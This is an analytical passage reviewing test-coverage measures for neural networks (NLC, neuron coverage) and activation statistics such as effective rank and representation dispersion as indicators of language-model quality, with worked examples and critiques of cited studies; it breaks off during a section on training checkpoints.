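Yuan and colleagues compared NLC with the older measures by building test suites whose order of coverage they considered obvious. They assumed that 10,000 real test photographs should have higher coverage than 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs, which should have higher coverage than 10,000 such copies. They also assumed that adversarial examples should have higher coverage than the test photographs. The table shows how much each suite increased coverage over the training data for ResNet50 on small photographs.

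| Test suite | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test photographs | 2.15 points | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 4.54 points | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 2.52 points | 0.05 |
| Adversarial examples, Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.90 points | 2.4 |
| Adversarial examples, projected gradient descent | 1.43 points | 22.9 |

NLC puts the suites in the expected order, but neuron coverage does not. NLC also gave the expected order for two other image classifiers, a text classifier and an image generator. Yuan and colleagues also perturbed 1,000 test photographs with the same two attacks, keeping only changes that did not alter the model's answer. They expected this suite to score below the full test set because it was a tenth of the size and caused no new errors. NLC gave it 0.20 or 0.13, depending on the attack, compared with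 1.03 for the full set. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage each ranked the perturbed photographs above the full set for one of the two attacks, so these measures seem to respond to the perturbation itself.

NLC values have no common scale across models. The same test photographs raised NLC by 0.61 on the classifier MobileNet, 1.03 on ResNet50 and 403.95 on VGG16. NLC can therefore be used to compare test suites on one model, but not to judge which model is better or which has been tested more thoroughly.

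### Monotonicity, order independence and boundedness

Kim and colleagues argued in 2026 that NLC lacks the three properties of code coverage that they consider essential. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also proposed surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but anyone can check the main argument by hand.

A coverage measure is monotonic if adding tests never lowers it. Variance is not monotonic. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the larger suite finds every fault that the smaller one finds and possibly more.

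In a large test suite, a new input lowers a neuron's variance whenever the neuron's activation on it lies within about one standard deviation of the mean. If the activations follow a bell curve, this is true of roughly two-thirds of ordinary inputs.

Yuan and colleagues knew about the problem and added a rule that updates the coverage only when it increases, so an input that would lower it has no effect on the calculation. But the rule makes NLC depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues calculate NLC for the first two orders below, and the third order gives yet another value.

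| Order of the four tests | Variance after each test | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | 0, 100, then both rejected | 100 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | 0, 25, 38.9, 62.5 | 62.5 |
| +10, +5, −10, −5 | 0, 6.25, 72.2, then one rejected | 72.2 |

Kim and colleagues tested how much the order of inputs affects NLC by shuffling a test set 20 times for each of three classifiers and comparing the lowest value with the highest. On small photographs, the lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, it was 7.46% to 10.42% below. Without shuffling, the value did not change.

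A 10% error would not reverse the comparison in the earlier table, where the real photographs had at least twice the NLC of the noisy copies. But it could easily change the result when a developer compares two sensible suites of similar quality, which is a more likely choice in practice. A developer could use the same order for every measurement, but the result would still depend on the order chosen.

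NLC is also unbounded, because variances and covariances can grow without limit. A developer with an NLC of 400 therefore cannot tell whether testing is nearly finished or has barely begun. Yuan and colleagues reply that neural networks have no equivalent of full code coverage and that developers should raise NLC as far as they can. They also suggest that a stable variance means the tests have explored nearly all the behaviour. The +5 and −5 tests are a counterexample, because under the increase-only rule they leave the value at 100 no matter how new the behaviour they exercise is.

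Thresholds and sections guarantee all three properties, because once a test has reached a section, no later test can undo it. Kim and colleagues therefore see a conflict between these properties and the requirements for continuous outputs and no user settings, although they think a measure based on volume might meet all the requirements. But the three properties don't make a measure informative. Neuron coverage has all of them and is only weakly related to faults. A measure that lacks them might still help to compare test suites.

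### What the sum of covariances leaves out

NLC reduces a whole table of covariances to one number, so very different tables can give the same result. Kim and colleagues give two examples for a layer of three neurons:

| | Σ₁: n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Σ₂: n₁ | n₂ | n₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| n₂ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| n₃ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so both layers have an NLC of 16/9, or about 1.78, even though NLC was supposed to capture differences in which neurons vary together. In Σ₁, n₁ varies with n₂, and n₂ with n₃. In Σ₂, n₁ and n₃ vary together, and n₂ is uncorrelated with either.

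The sum can also rank the wrong suite higher, as a simpler case shows. Take two neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one suite they vary independently, so their covariance is 0 and NLC is (4 + 4)/4 = 2. In a second suite they always rise and fall together, so their covariance is 4 and NLC is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4. The second suite has twice the coverage even though all its activations lie on a single line.

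Kim and colleagues propose the determinant of the covariance matrix instead. It is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances of the activations along their main directions, and it is proportional to the squared volume that the activations occupy. The determinant is 56 for Σ₁ and 48 for Σ₂. In the two-neuron case, it is 16 for the independent neurons and 0 for the ones that move together, so it correctly ranks the independent neurons higher.

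The determinant would also avoid a problem with most of the measures so far, because rotating a layer's activations leaves it unchanged, and rescaling a neuron multiplies it by the same factor for every suite, so the ratio between two suites stays the same. However, the determinant is zero if any neuron never varies or if the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, and large networks will often meet one of these conditions. Kim and colleagues also concede that the determinant takes a lot of computation and inherits the problems with monotonicity, order and bounds.

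Adding up the layers also lets those with large activations dominate the total. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the last layer accounted for over 89% of NLC in every case. That layer probably holds the model's scores for each class, because Yuan and colleagues list 26,570 neurons for ResNet50 with 10 classes and 27,560 with 1,000 classes, so the 990 extra neurons match the 990 extra classes. If it does, NLC mostly measures how widely the class scores vary, which a tester could calculate without looking at the inner layers. Reporting each layer separately, as Kim and colleagues recommend, would at least make this visible.

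### Whether a better suite must have higher coverage

Yuan and colleagues assume in their comparison that a test suite has higher coverage if it is more diverse or finds more faults. Kim and colleagues reject this assumption. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug may run only a few lines, while a large suite may run nearly every line and find no bugs. Similarly, a suite of adversarial examples might find many faults but miss most of the model's normal behaviour. On this view, ranking such a suite above the ordinary test set does not show that a coverage measure is correct.

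They tested the claim about faults on a classifier of small photographs. A tool called DeepCrime made 101 mutants, which are versions of the model with planted faults that resemble developers' mistakes. A test suite kills a mutant if it reveals a difference between the mutant and the original model. The ordinary test photographs killed 44 mutants. Photographs with adversarial perturbations that did not change the model's answers killed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such photographs should rank lower.

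A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the perturbed suite is better. The suites may also differ in size, because Kim and colleagues describe perturbing the original test set, while Yuan and colleagues used only a tenth of theirs. Still, a near tie casts doubt on an order that was supposed to be obvious. Perturbed photographs plausibly lie closer to the boundary between classes, where a small change to the model is more likely to change its answer.

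Their counterexample on diversity is less convincing. They compared histograms of neuron activations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs differed from the full test set by about 0.00006, while copies of 100 similar photographs from a single cluster differed by 0.011. A small, varied sample can evidently reproduce the overall activation levels of a large test set.

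Noisy copies of 100 photographs are still not as good a test as 10,000 different photographs. A classifier that is 92% accurate misreads about 800 of 10,000 photographs but only about 8 of a random 100. Noise may add some errors, but it won't add the missing scenes. Yuan and colleagues were probably right that the real test set is better than the copies, but they had less reason to treat that judgement as the correct ranking of the two sets' coverage. Also, a measure that can distinguish 10,000 scenes from 100 may still be unable to distinguish a good suite from an average one.

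### NLC as a guide for generating inputs

NLC has better support as a guide for generating tests. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 photographs and applied alterations such as contrast changes, rotation and blurring. For each photograph, they tried up to 50 alterations and kept the first that raised coverage and stayed within a limit on the amount of change. They then used the kept images as starting points for further alterations. As a baseline, they kept every random alteration without checking coverage or the limit.

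| Guidance for ResNet50 | Small photographs: misread / kept | ImageNet: misread / kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

The images found with NLC were also slightly more natural than those from the random baseline, as measured by two standard metrics. On ImageNet, the model's wrong answers covered 732 classes for the NLC images and 595 for the baseline images.

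Kim and colleagues consider this experiment properly designed. The failures of monotonicity and boundedness matter less here, because the search uses the measure only to choose which image to keep next. The comparison with the random baseline is still uneven, since the guided search may examine many images for each one it keeps. Counting misread images per image examined, or per hour, would be fairer. The comparison with the other coverage measures is sounder, because all the measures were tested with the same procedure. On small photographs, the model misread 87% of the images kept under NLC and 59% of those kept under neuron coverage.

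This is the strongest result for NLC, but it isn't clear that the inner layers contribute much to it. If most of NLC comes from the class scores, a search that used only the spread of those scores might find just as many errors. Running the search without the other layers would settle the question.

### What counts as a neuron in a language model

Almost all of this evidence comes from image models. Ren and colleagues believe theirs is the first study of such measures on transformer language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its blocks has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately.

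Ren and colleagues count four sets of numbers in each block as neurons: the combined outputs of the attention heads, the attention module's final output, the numbers inside the feed-forward module just after its activation function, and that module's final output. They exclude the attention module's queries, keys and values. Of the four sets, only the numbers inside the feed-forward module come directly from an activation function, and Arora and colleagues found that the case for treating single neurons as meaningful is strongest there.

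Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over all the tokens in a text. This makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a strong response to just a few tokens. In a text of 40 tokens, a neuron with an activation of 4 on one token and 0 on the other 39 has an average of 0.1, well below all the thresholds they used. A neuron that responds to one rare word may therefore never count as covered.

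The study lists six models: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA. LLaMA, the newest and largest, dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The others are several years older. The study reports individual results only for BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Most of the tasks are classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, but the study also tests translation and summarisation. The results are therefore weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026, which are far more capable and mostly generate long answers.

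Ren and colleagues tested neuron coverage at three thresholds, k-multisection coverage with three different numbers of sections, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, and NLC with and without the increase-only rule. They also tested causal coverage, which estimates the share of connections between neurons whose causal effect shows up in the test data. They applied these 11 settings to three models, for a total of 33 configurations.

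### Errors compared with noise

They first tested whether wrong answers add more coverage than any unfamiliar input would. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, then made 5,000 noisy versions that left the answer unchanged and 5,000 adversarial versions that changed it. In one question, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect on the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. They added each set to the original texts and measured the increase in coverage.

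The table shows some of the results, averaged over models of the same type. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, generate text one token at a time. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, process the whole text at once.

| Measure | Models | Increase from noise | Increase from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | decoder-only | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | encoder-only | 2.4 points | 2.6 points |
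| Boundary | decoder-only | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong activation | encoder-only | 19.4 points | 20.1 points |

The study states that erroneous inputs added an average of only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones, though the calculation just before that statement gives 0.28%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from adding unfamiliar text. Adding 5,000 misspelled questions would make a test suite look much more thorough, even if the model answered them all correctly.

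The average hides some variation. It combines measures with different scales and includes cases where BERT had already reached 100% neuron coverage and could not go higher. For decoder-only models at the highest threshold, errors added more than twice as much coverage as noise, and the difference was statistically significant. This is the most promising exception, but the attacks may also have changed the texts more heavily than the noise did. Matching the attacked and noisy texts by the number and position of the changes would show whether the remaining difference is related to errors.

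### Diversity and class balance

Ren and colleagues repeated Yuan and colleagues' test of suite diversity, using real texts instead of photographs and small wording changes instead of noise. They expected the real texts to have the highest coverage, followed by a large set of altered copies of a few texts, then a smaller set of such copies. Coverage followed this order in 26 of the 33 configurations for classification and in 18 of the 22 for translation and summarisation.

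Boundary, strong activation and causal coverage gave the expected order every time. NLC did worst, giving it in 3 of 6 configurations for classification and 1 of 4 for the other tasks, although the researchers who proposed NLC also devised the test. The older measures did much better than they had on images. With ResNet50, neuron coverage had been higher for 100,000 noisy copies than for the real photographs, but on Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.75 it was 37.1% for the real texts and 31.3% for the larger set of copies.

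The reason the results reversed is unclear. Noise in an image may push neurons into more new states than rewording a text does, especially when the activations are averaged over the whole text. Yuan and colleagues also reported only the increase in coverage over the training data, while Ren and colleagues reported total coverage. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, success on this test seems to depend as much on the set-up as on the measure. Kim and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the test assumes that more diverse suites should have more coverage.

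To study class balance, Ren and colleagues compared three suites: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 2,500 from each of two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of the 33 configurations. On Llama 2, for example, strong activation coverage rose from 29.1% to 32.7% to 45.1%.

The increase from 32.7% to 45.1% is the informative one because both suites contain 5,000 texts. The first increase is less informative if the larger suite includes the smaller one, since adding texts cannot lower a monotone measure. The result is good evidence that these measures can detect an entirely missing class. That is a fairly easy task, though. A tester with labels could count the texts in each class, and without labels, the model's own answers would usually reveal that a class was missing. Coverage would be more useful if it detected missing kinds of text within a class, which this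 experiment did not test.

### Guiding the search for errors in text

Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide how they generated adversarial texts. They started with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage, they queued it to be altered again. Each method produced 10,000 texts.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Extra time |
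|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | about 97 seconds |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | about 157 seconds |
| Boundary | 1,815 | about 115 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | about 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 adversarial texts, or 0.15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Using all three measures raised the share of adversarial texts by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. In translation and summarisation, changes guided by the combined measures lowered the models' scores by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes.

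The combined gain is probably too large to be chance, but coverage may not have caused it. In Ren and colleagues' description, the baseline alters only the original texts, while the guided search also alters texts it has already altered. Changes can therefore accumulate, and a text with several changes is more likely to mislead the model. Combining the measures should strengthen this effect, because a text is queued if any of the three rises. A search that queued the same number of altered texts at random would separate the benefit of coverage from the benefit of making more changes.

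## Whether activation statistics show how good a model is

A developer can also compare the coverage of different networks on the same inputs, instead of comparing test suites, as Usman and colleagues suggested. This coverage often differs a great deal between networks.

There is little sign that such differences reflect quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no clear link between a network's coverage and its resistance to adversarial examples. This is unsurprising given how coverage behaves in the two-pixel network. At a threshold of zero, two dusk images give that network 100% coverage with or without neuron C, which causes all its errors. Adding a neuron whose bias is so negative that it never fires lowers the original network's coverage to 75% without changing any of its answers.

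Newer proposals describe the overall shape of a layer's activity, such as how many directions it varies in, instead of counting neurons.

### Effective rank, participation ratio and dispersion

Two of these measures start from the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over a set of inputs. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the activations' main directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and then

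effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) call effective rank "RankMe" in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. The table shows both measures for a layer of three neurons whose total variance is always 12.

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
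| 12, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both measures give 3 when all three directions have the same variance and 1 when only one direction varies. They differ between these extremes because the participation ratio squares the variances, which gives a dominant direction more weight.

Researchers compute effective rank in different ways. Some use a matrix's singular values, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues up to a constant factor. In the second row, that changes the shares from 67%, 17% and 17% to 50%, 25% and 25%, and the effective rank from 2.38 to 2.83. Many also divide the result by the number of available dimensions and report a percentage. Figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

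Representation dispersion takes the vector of activations for each input and averages the cosine distance over all pairs of inputs:

dispersion = average of (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. For the three features in the earlier two-neuron layer, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), the distances are 1, 0.29 and 0.29, so dispersion is 0.53.

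All three measures stay the same if someone rotates the activations, which is an improvement on neuron coverage. But rescaling neurons can still change them. Suppose two ReLU neurons vary independently, each with variance 1, so the effective rank is 2. If someone scales one of them up by a factor of 10 without changing the network's answers, the variances become 100 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.06.

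Dispersion has a similar weakness. Adding 10 to every activation turns the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (11, 10) and (10, 11), which lowers the cosine distance between them from 1 to 0.005. The next layer can cancel the addition by adjusting its biases. These statistics therefore depend partly on how a network happens to store its information, and only experiments can show whether they are linked to quality.

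### Why a collapsed representation should hurt

There is a reasonable argument that very low rank is bad. A language model's last layer turns a text into a vector h. The unembedding matrix W has one row per token, and the product W·h gives a score for every possible next token.

Suppose the representations collapse so completely that every text gives a vector on one line through the origin, h = c·u, where only c depends on the text. The token scores W·h are then c·(W·u). The same token scores highest for every positive c, and a negative c reverses the order, so the token that was last scores highest. Only two tokens can therefore score highest, whatever the text.

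Milder collapse could also hurt if texts that need different continuations end up with nearly the same activations. But this argument only supports a minimum rank, not the claim that higher is always better, because noise also has a high rank. For example, three neurons that produce independent random numbers of equal variance reach the maximum of 3. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues similarly warn in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) that a matrix can have a high rank yet be as uninformative as one with random weights. They add that low rank may be enough for tasks such as classification, where the outputs need only a few directions.

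### Dispersion within one model

The most favourable recent evidence concerns dispersion. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares dispersion with perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

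In one study, researchers ran 100,000 passages of 512 tokens through each model and grouped passages with similar perplexity. The final-layer vectors were more spread out for groups that the model predicted well. This held for several model families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and for encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the relation was absent in early layers and grew stronger in later ones.

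The same pattern appeared with right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues grouped questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, into sets of 100 and varied the share that the model answered correctly. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, dispersion rose steadily from 0.080 when all the answers were wrong to 0.140 when all were right. The perplexity of the questions barely changed, so dispersion carried information that perplexity did not.

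It is less clear what information dispersion carries. MMLU covers many subjects, and if a model's errors are concentrated in a few of them, the questions it gets wrong will be more alike than the ones it gets right. Their vectors would then lie closer together even if dispersion had nothing to do with understanding. Comparing right and wrong answers within each subject would be fairer.

Li and colleagues also used dispersion to predict accuracy. They fitted a curve to a labelled 30% of MMLU questions, and its predictions for the rest were off by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on average. But this method requires a labelled sample, and the accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen labelled questions already estimates overall accuracy with a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Dispersion would save more labelling if the same curve worked on new kinds of questions, but Li and colleagues describe it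 as specific to one model and one domain.

### Dispersion between models

Each of these comparisons is between texts on the same model, so they do not show that models with more dispersed vectors are better. The tables by Li and colleagues give good reason to doubt that they are. The table below shows dispersion for three Llama models on MMLU and on QuAIL, another set of questions.

| Model | MMLU, all wrong | MMLU, all right | QuAIL, all wrong | QuAIL, all right |
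|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.0425 | 0.0584 | 0.1884 | 0.1938 |
| 3 billion | 0.0923 | 0.1525 | 0.1014 | 0.1259 |
| 8 billion | 0.0801 | 0.1395 | 0.0656 | 0.0893 |

Dispersion is higher for right answers in every row. But on QuAIL, the smallest model's dispersion on wrong answers is more than twice the largest model's on right answers. On MMLU, the smallest model has the lowest dispersion. Ranking the three models by dispersion therefore gives a different order on each set of questions.

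Li and colleagues propose a different score for choosing between models, the dispersion gap, which is computed from the rows of the unembedding matrix rather than activations. For mathematics, the gap is the average distance between the vectors for digits plus the average distance between the vectors for digits and those for ordinary words. They report a rank correlation above 0.95 between this gap and the accuracy of Qwen models on a mathematics test.

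In their table of distances, the model with the larger gap is always more accurate when the models are the same size. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between gap and accuracy is only about 0.43. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 49.8% accuracy has a gap of 2.59, while a 14-billion-parameter model with 93.9% accuracy has a gap of 2.21. Even within a size, the more accurate models are mostly those with extra training in mathematics, which probably both moves the digit vectors and improves the answers.

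They also followed one model, Olmo-7B, through 30 stages of training. The gap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on mathematics and 0.95 with accuracy on programming. But accuracy mostly improves during training, so the number of training steps would presumably correlate about as well.

### Changing dispersion directly

Correlations cannot settle whether dispersion helps a model predict, so Li and colleagues changed it during training. They trained GPT-2 small with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

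total loss = prediction loss − λ · dispersion

A positive λ rewards the model for spreading its final-layer vectors apart. A separate experiment reversed the sign to pull the vectors closer together. The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia text after 1,000 training steps, where lower is better.

| Learning rate | Ordinary training | Vectors pushed apart | Vectors squeezed together |
|---|---|---|---|
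| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

This is better evidence than any of the correlations, because Li and colleagues controlled the dispersion. It fits the idea that too little dispersion hurts performance. The benefit of adding more is small, 1 to 3%, and some of it may be due to chance, since they tried eleven values of λ for each learning rate and kept the best. The gain was larger, about 7% at the lowest learning rate, when they trained on encyclopedia text and program code together and pushed their representations apart.

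The squeezing result is harder to interpret because a strong second goal may do damage whatever it is, as with the coverage term that Harel-Canada and colleagues added to their attacks. Li and colleagues also stopped training after 1,000 steps, when the models were still poor, so the experiment cannot show whether dispersion matters in a fully trained model.

### Effective rank in 108 language models

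Kulkarni and colleagues ran the most careful test so far of whether rank indicates quality. Earlier researchers had linked low rank to poor performance mainly in Pythia, a single family of small language models. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models themselves, in six sizes from 4 million to 75 million parameters (not counting the word vectors), on 8 to 128 billion tokens of mixed text called the Pile. They changed five things:

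- the number of training tokens
- the batch size, which is how many passages the model processes before each update of its weights
- the weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every update
- the learning rate, which sets the size of each update
- how far the learning rate falls by the end of training

One baseline combination appears in all five groups of runs, so the 108 models cover 84 distinct combinations of size and settings.

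Their main measure is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix W, as a percentage of its maximum. This is a statistic of the model's weights, not its activations. They also measured the effective rank of the final-layer vectors for the last token of each text, which is an activation measure in the sense used here.

Models with a higher unembedding rank generally had a lower loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gives to the correct next token. But the models with the highest loss did not have the lowest rank, and models with almost the same loss could have very different ranks. Rank ranged from 40% to 80% among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5.

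### How training settings move rank and loss

The training settings explain much of this pattern, because they affect both rank and loss, often in different ways.

| Change in training | Unembedding rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | rises in the smallest models; moderate decay helps larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | changes little | falls in small models, rises in larger ones |
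| Learning rate stays at 10% of its peak instead of falling to near zero | rises | rises |
| More training tokens | rises | falls |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower the rank because a few very common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of W in similar directions. Larger batches average over more text, which weakens this effect. Increasing the batch size past a certain point no longer improves the model, but the rank remains high.

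Only the last row shows the pattern expected of a quality measure, and even that result is ambiguous. Kulkarni and colleagues used larger batches for the longer training runs to keep the number of updates the same, so the extra tokens may have lowered the loss while the larger batches raised the rank.

The choice of architecture can also raise the unembedding rank without consistently improving the loss. Tying, which means using one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them, raised the rank in all three model sizes that Kulkarni and colleagues tested. The loss rose slightly, from 6.68 to 6.78 at 4 million parameters and from 4.97 to 5.00 at 28 million, but fell from 4.62 to 4.59 at 75 million.

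### What remains after controlling for the settings

Kulkarni and colleagues then measured how closely rank and loss were related after controlling for all the training settings. The table shows the rank correlations before and after this control for the unembedding matrix and the final-layer vectors. A negative value means models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss.

| Loss measured on | Unembedding: before | Unembedding: after | Final layer: before | Final layer: after |
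|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Program code | −0.67 | −0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| The Pile, after compressing the model | −0.69 | −0.21 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Program code, after compressing the model | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Mathematical text, after further training on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | 0.91 | −0.31 |

The correlations look strong before the control, but a high rank seems good in the unembedding matrix and bad in the final layer. After the control, nearly all the correlations are close to zero. A second table in the same paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the first entry after the control, which would still be a weak correlation.

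This control may be too strict to show that rank has no causal role. If large batches improve a model by raising its rank, removing the effect of batch size also removes a real effect of rank. Kulkarni and colleagues themselves describe their evidence as observational. This problem matters less for someone who wants to use rank as an indicator. When they used a linear fit to remove only the effects of model size and number of tokens, the correlation between unembedding rank and loss on the Pile was −0.21. Under the assumptions of the table in the first section, someone who used rank to pick the better of two similar models would be right about 57% of the time.

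The corresponding figure for the final layer was −0.01, so the original 0.77 seems to come almost entirely from model size and training length. Adding either kind of rank also barely improved a prediction of loss from size, computing power and tokens. Final-layer rank varied little between training settings, so it was unlikely to distinguish good settings from bad ones.

### Different kinds of performance

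A measure could fail to predict ordinary loss and still be a useful warning of some other problem. Kulkarni and colleagues tested several.

Distribution shift was tested by measuring loss on program code, which differed from most of the training text. Loss on ordinary text predicted loss on code almost linearly, and much better than activation rank did. A developer who already knows the loss on ordinary text therefore gains little from also computing the rank.

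After fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of data, however, neither rank nor the original loss reliably predicted how well a model learned to write Python. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. The models with the weakest weight decay, which had the most collapsed unembedding matrices, tended to do best on the original text afterwards, so rejecting models for low rank would have excluded them.

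Rank did better at predicting damage from quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. Some 4-million-parameter models with weak weight decay had a good loss but lost much of their performance after quantisation, and their very low rank was a sign of this weakness that the ordinary loss missed. The relation between rank and damage was nearly monotonic in the 4-million-parameter models but inconsistent in the 75-million-parameter ones. Quantising a model and testing it would measure the damage directly.

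Activation statistics might also help detect when a small model starts to get worse late in training. Pythia-14M's unembedding rank drops sharply at about the time the model starts to get worse, which led earlier researchers to blame the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration except for how its attention modules were arranged. Its loss did not get worse and its rank did not collapse. When they used small batches and only 8 billion tokens, the rank fell a long way but the loss still did not rise.

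The short run shows a model can have a low rank without getting worse, but it doesn't rule out harm from low rank after much longer training. Kulkarni and colleagues also suggest that a sudden fall in rank may matter more than a low level, since the fall in their model was gradual. A sharp drop is probably worth investigating, but they advise against stopping a training run just because the rank is falling.

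These results come from very small models. A loss of 5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148, far worse than that of any model in practical use. Unembedding rank varied less with batch size in the larger models, so it may be even less informative in models of practical size, but that would need testing.

### Eight larger models

In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models of more practical sizes, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They ran 100 general prompts through each model and computed the effective rank and participation ratio of the final layer's activations, both as a share of the maximum. They also computed the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model is confident.

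Entropy, effective rank and participation ratio all correlated negatively with scores on three benchmarks, which cover knowledge, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. The nine correlations ranged from about −0.32 to −0.75, so models with lower values on these measures tended to score higher. Only one correlation, which involved entropy, was statistically significant.

With eight models, even a measured correlation of −0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to −0.94. The models also come from only three families, and related models don't provide independent evidence. The consistent negative sign is therefore suggestive at best.

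Still, the direction agrees with the final-layer results of Kulkarni and colleagues before they controlled for size. Dividing by the number of dimensions may partly explain this. If a narrow model and a wide one both use about 50 dimensions, that is 5% of a layer with 1,000 neurons but 1.25% of a layer with 4,000. The wider model will usually be larger and score better, so a low percentage will seem to correlate with quality.

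Chakraborty and colleagues found that controlling for model size weakened the correlation between entropy and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The rank correlation went from −0.80 to −0.29, which was not significant. The correlations for activation rank need the same check before anyone treats them as evidence about model quality.

They found stronger correlations on a task they designed themselves, in which the model continues a sequence such as DYDYDY. Performance correlated at −0.79 with participation ratio and −0.71 with effective rank. But they had designed the task with compact representations in mind, and they did not adjust the significance tests for the number of correlations they computed. On an existing task of completing bracket sequences, effective rank correlated with performance at −0.69, just short of significance.

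The measurements are reasonably stable if everyone follows the same procedure. The order of the models by effective rank was similar on three collections of text, and 100 prompts gave almost the same order as 1,000. With only 10 prompts, however, the order by participation ratio was unrelated to the order with 1,000. The order also depends on how the results are summarised. Chakraborty and colleagues measured each model on texts of several lengths and reported its highest effective rank, but using the lowest instead tended to reverse the order, with a correlation of −0.31 between the two rankings.

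Chakraborty and colleagues present the profile as a complement to benchmarks, arguing that two models with similar scores can work differently inside. Their figures support this. Mistral-7B and Qwen-3B have similar scores on the reasoning benchmark, but Qwen-3B has a much lower effective rank. That their scores are so close despite this difference is also a reason not to treat effective rank as a measure of quality.

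### Sudden changes during training

Comparing stages of a single training run avoids many of these problems because the model's size and architecture stay the same. Wen and colleagues did this with checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They used the OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and the Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion.

Researchers built simple tests in which an easy pattern leads to the wrong answer. One test shows the model a list of solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern gives the next number in the list, while one that does the subtraction gives 8. Other tests reverse the labels on example film reviews, labelling positive reviews negative, or ask true-or-false questions whose correct answers sound wrong.

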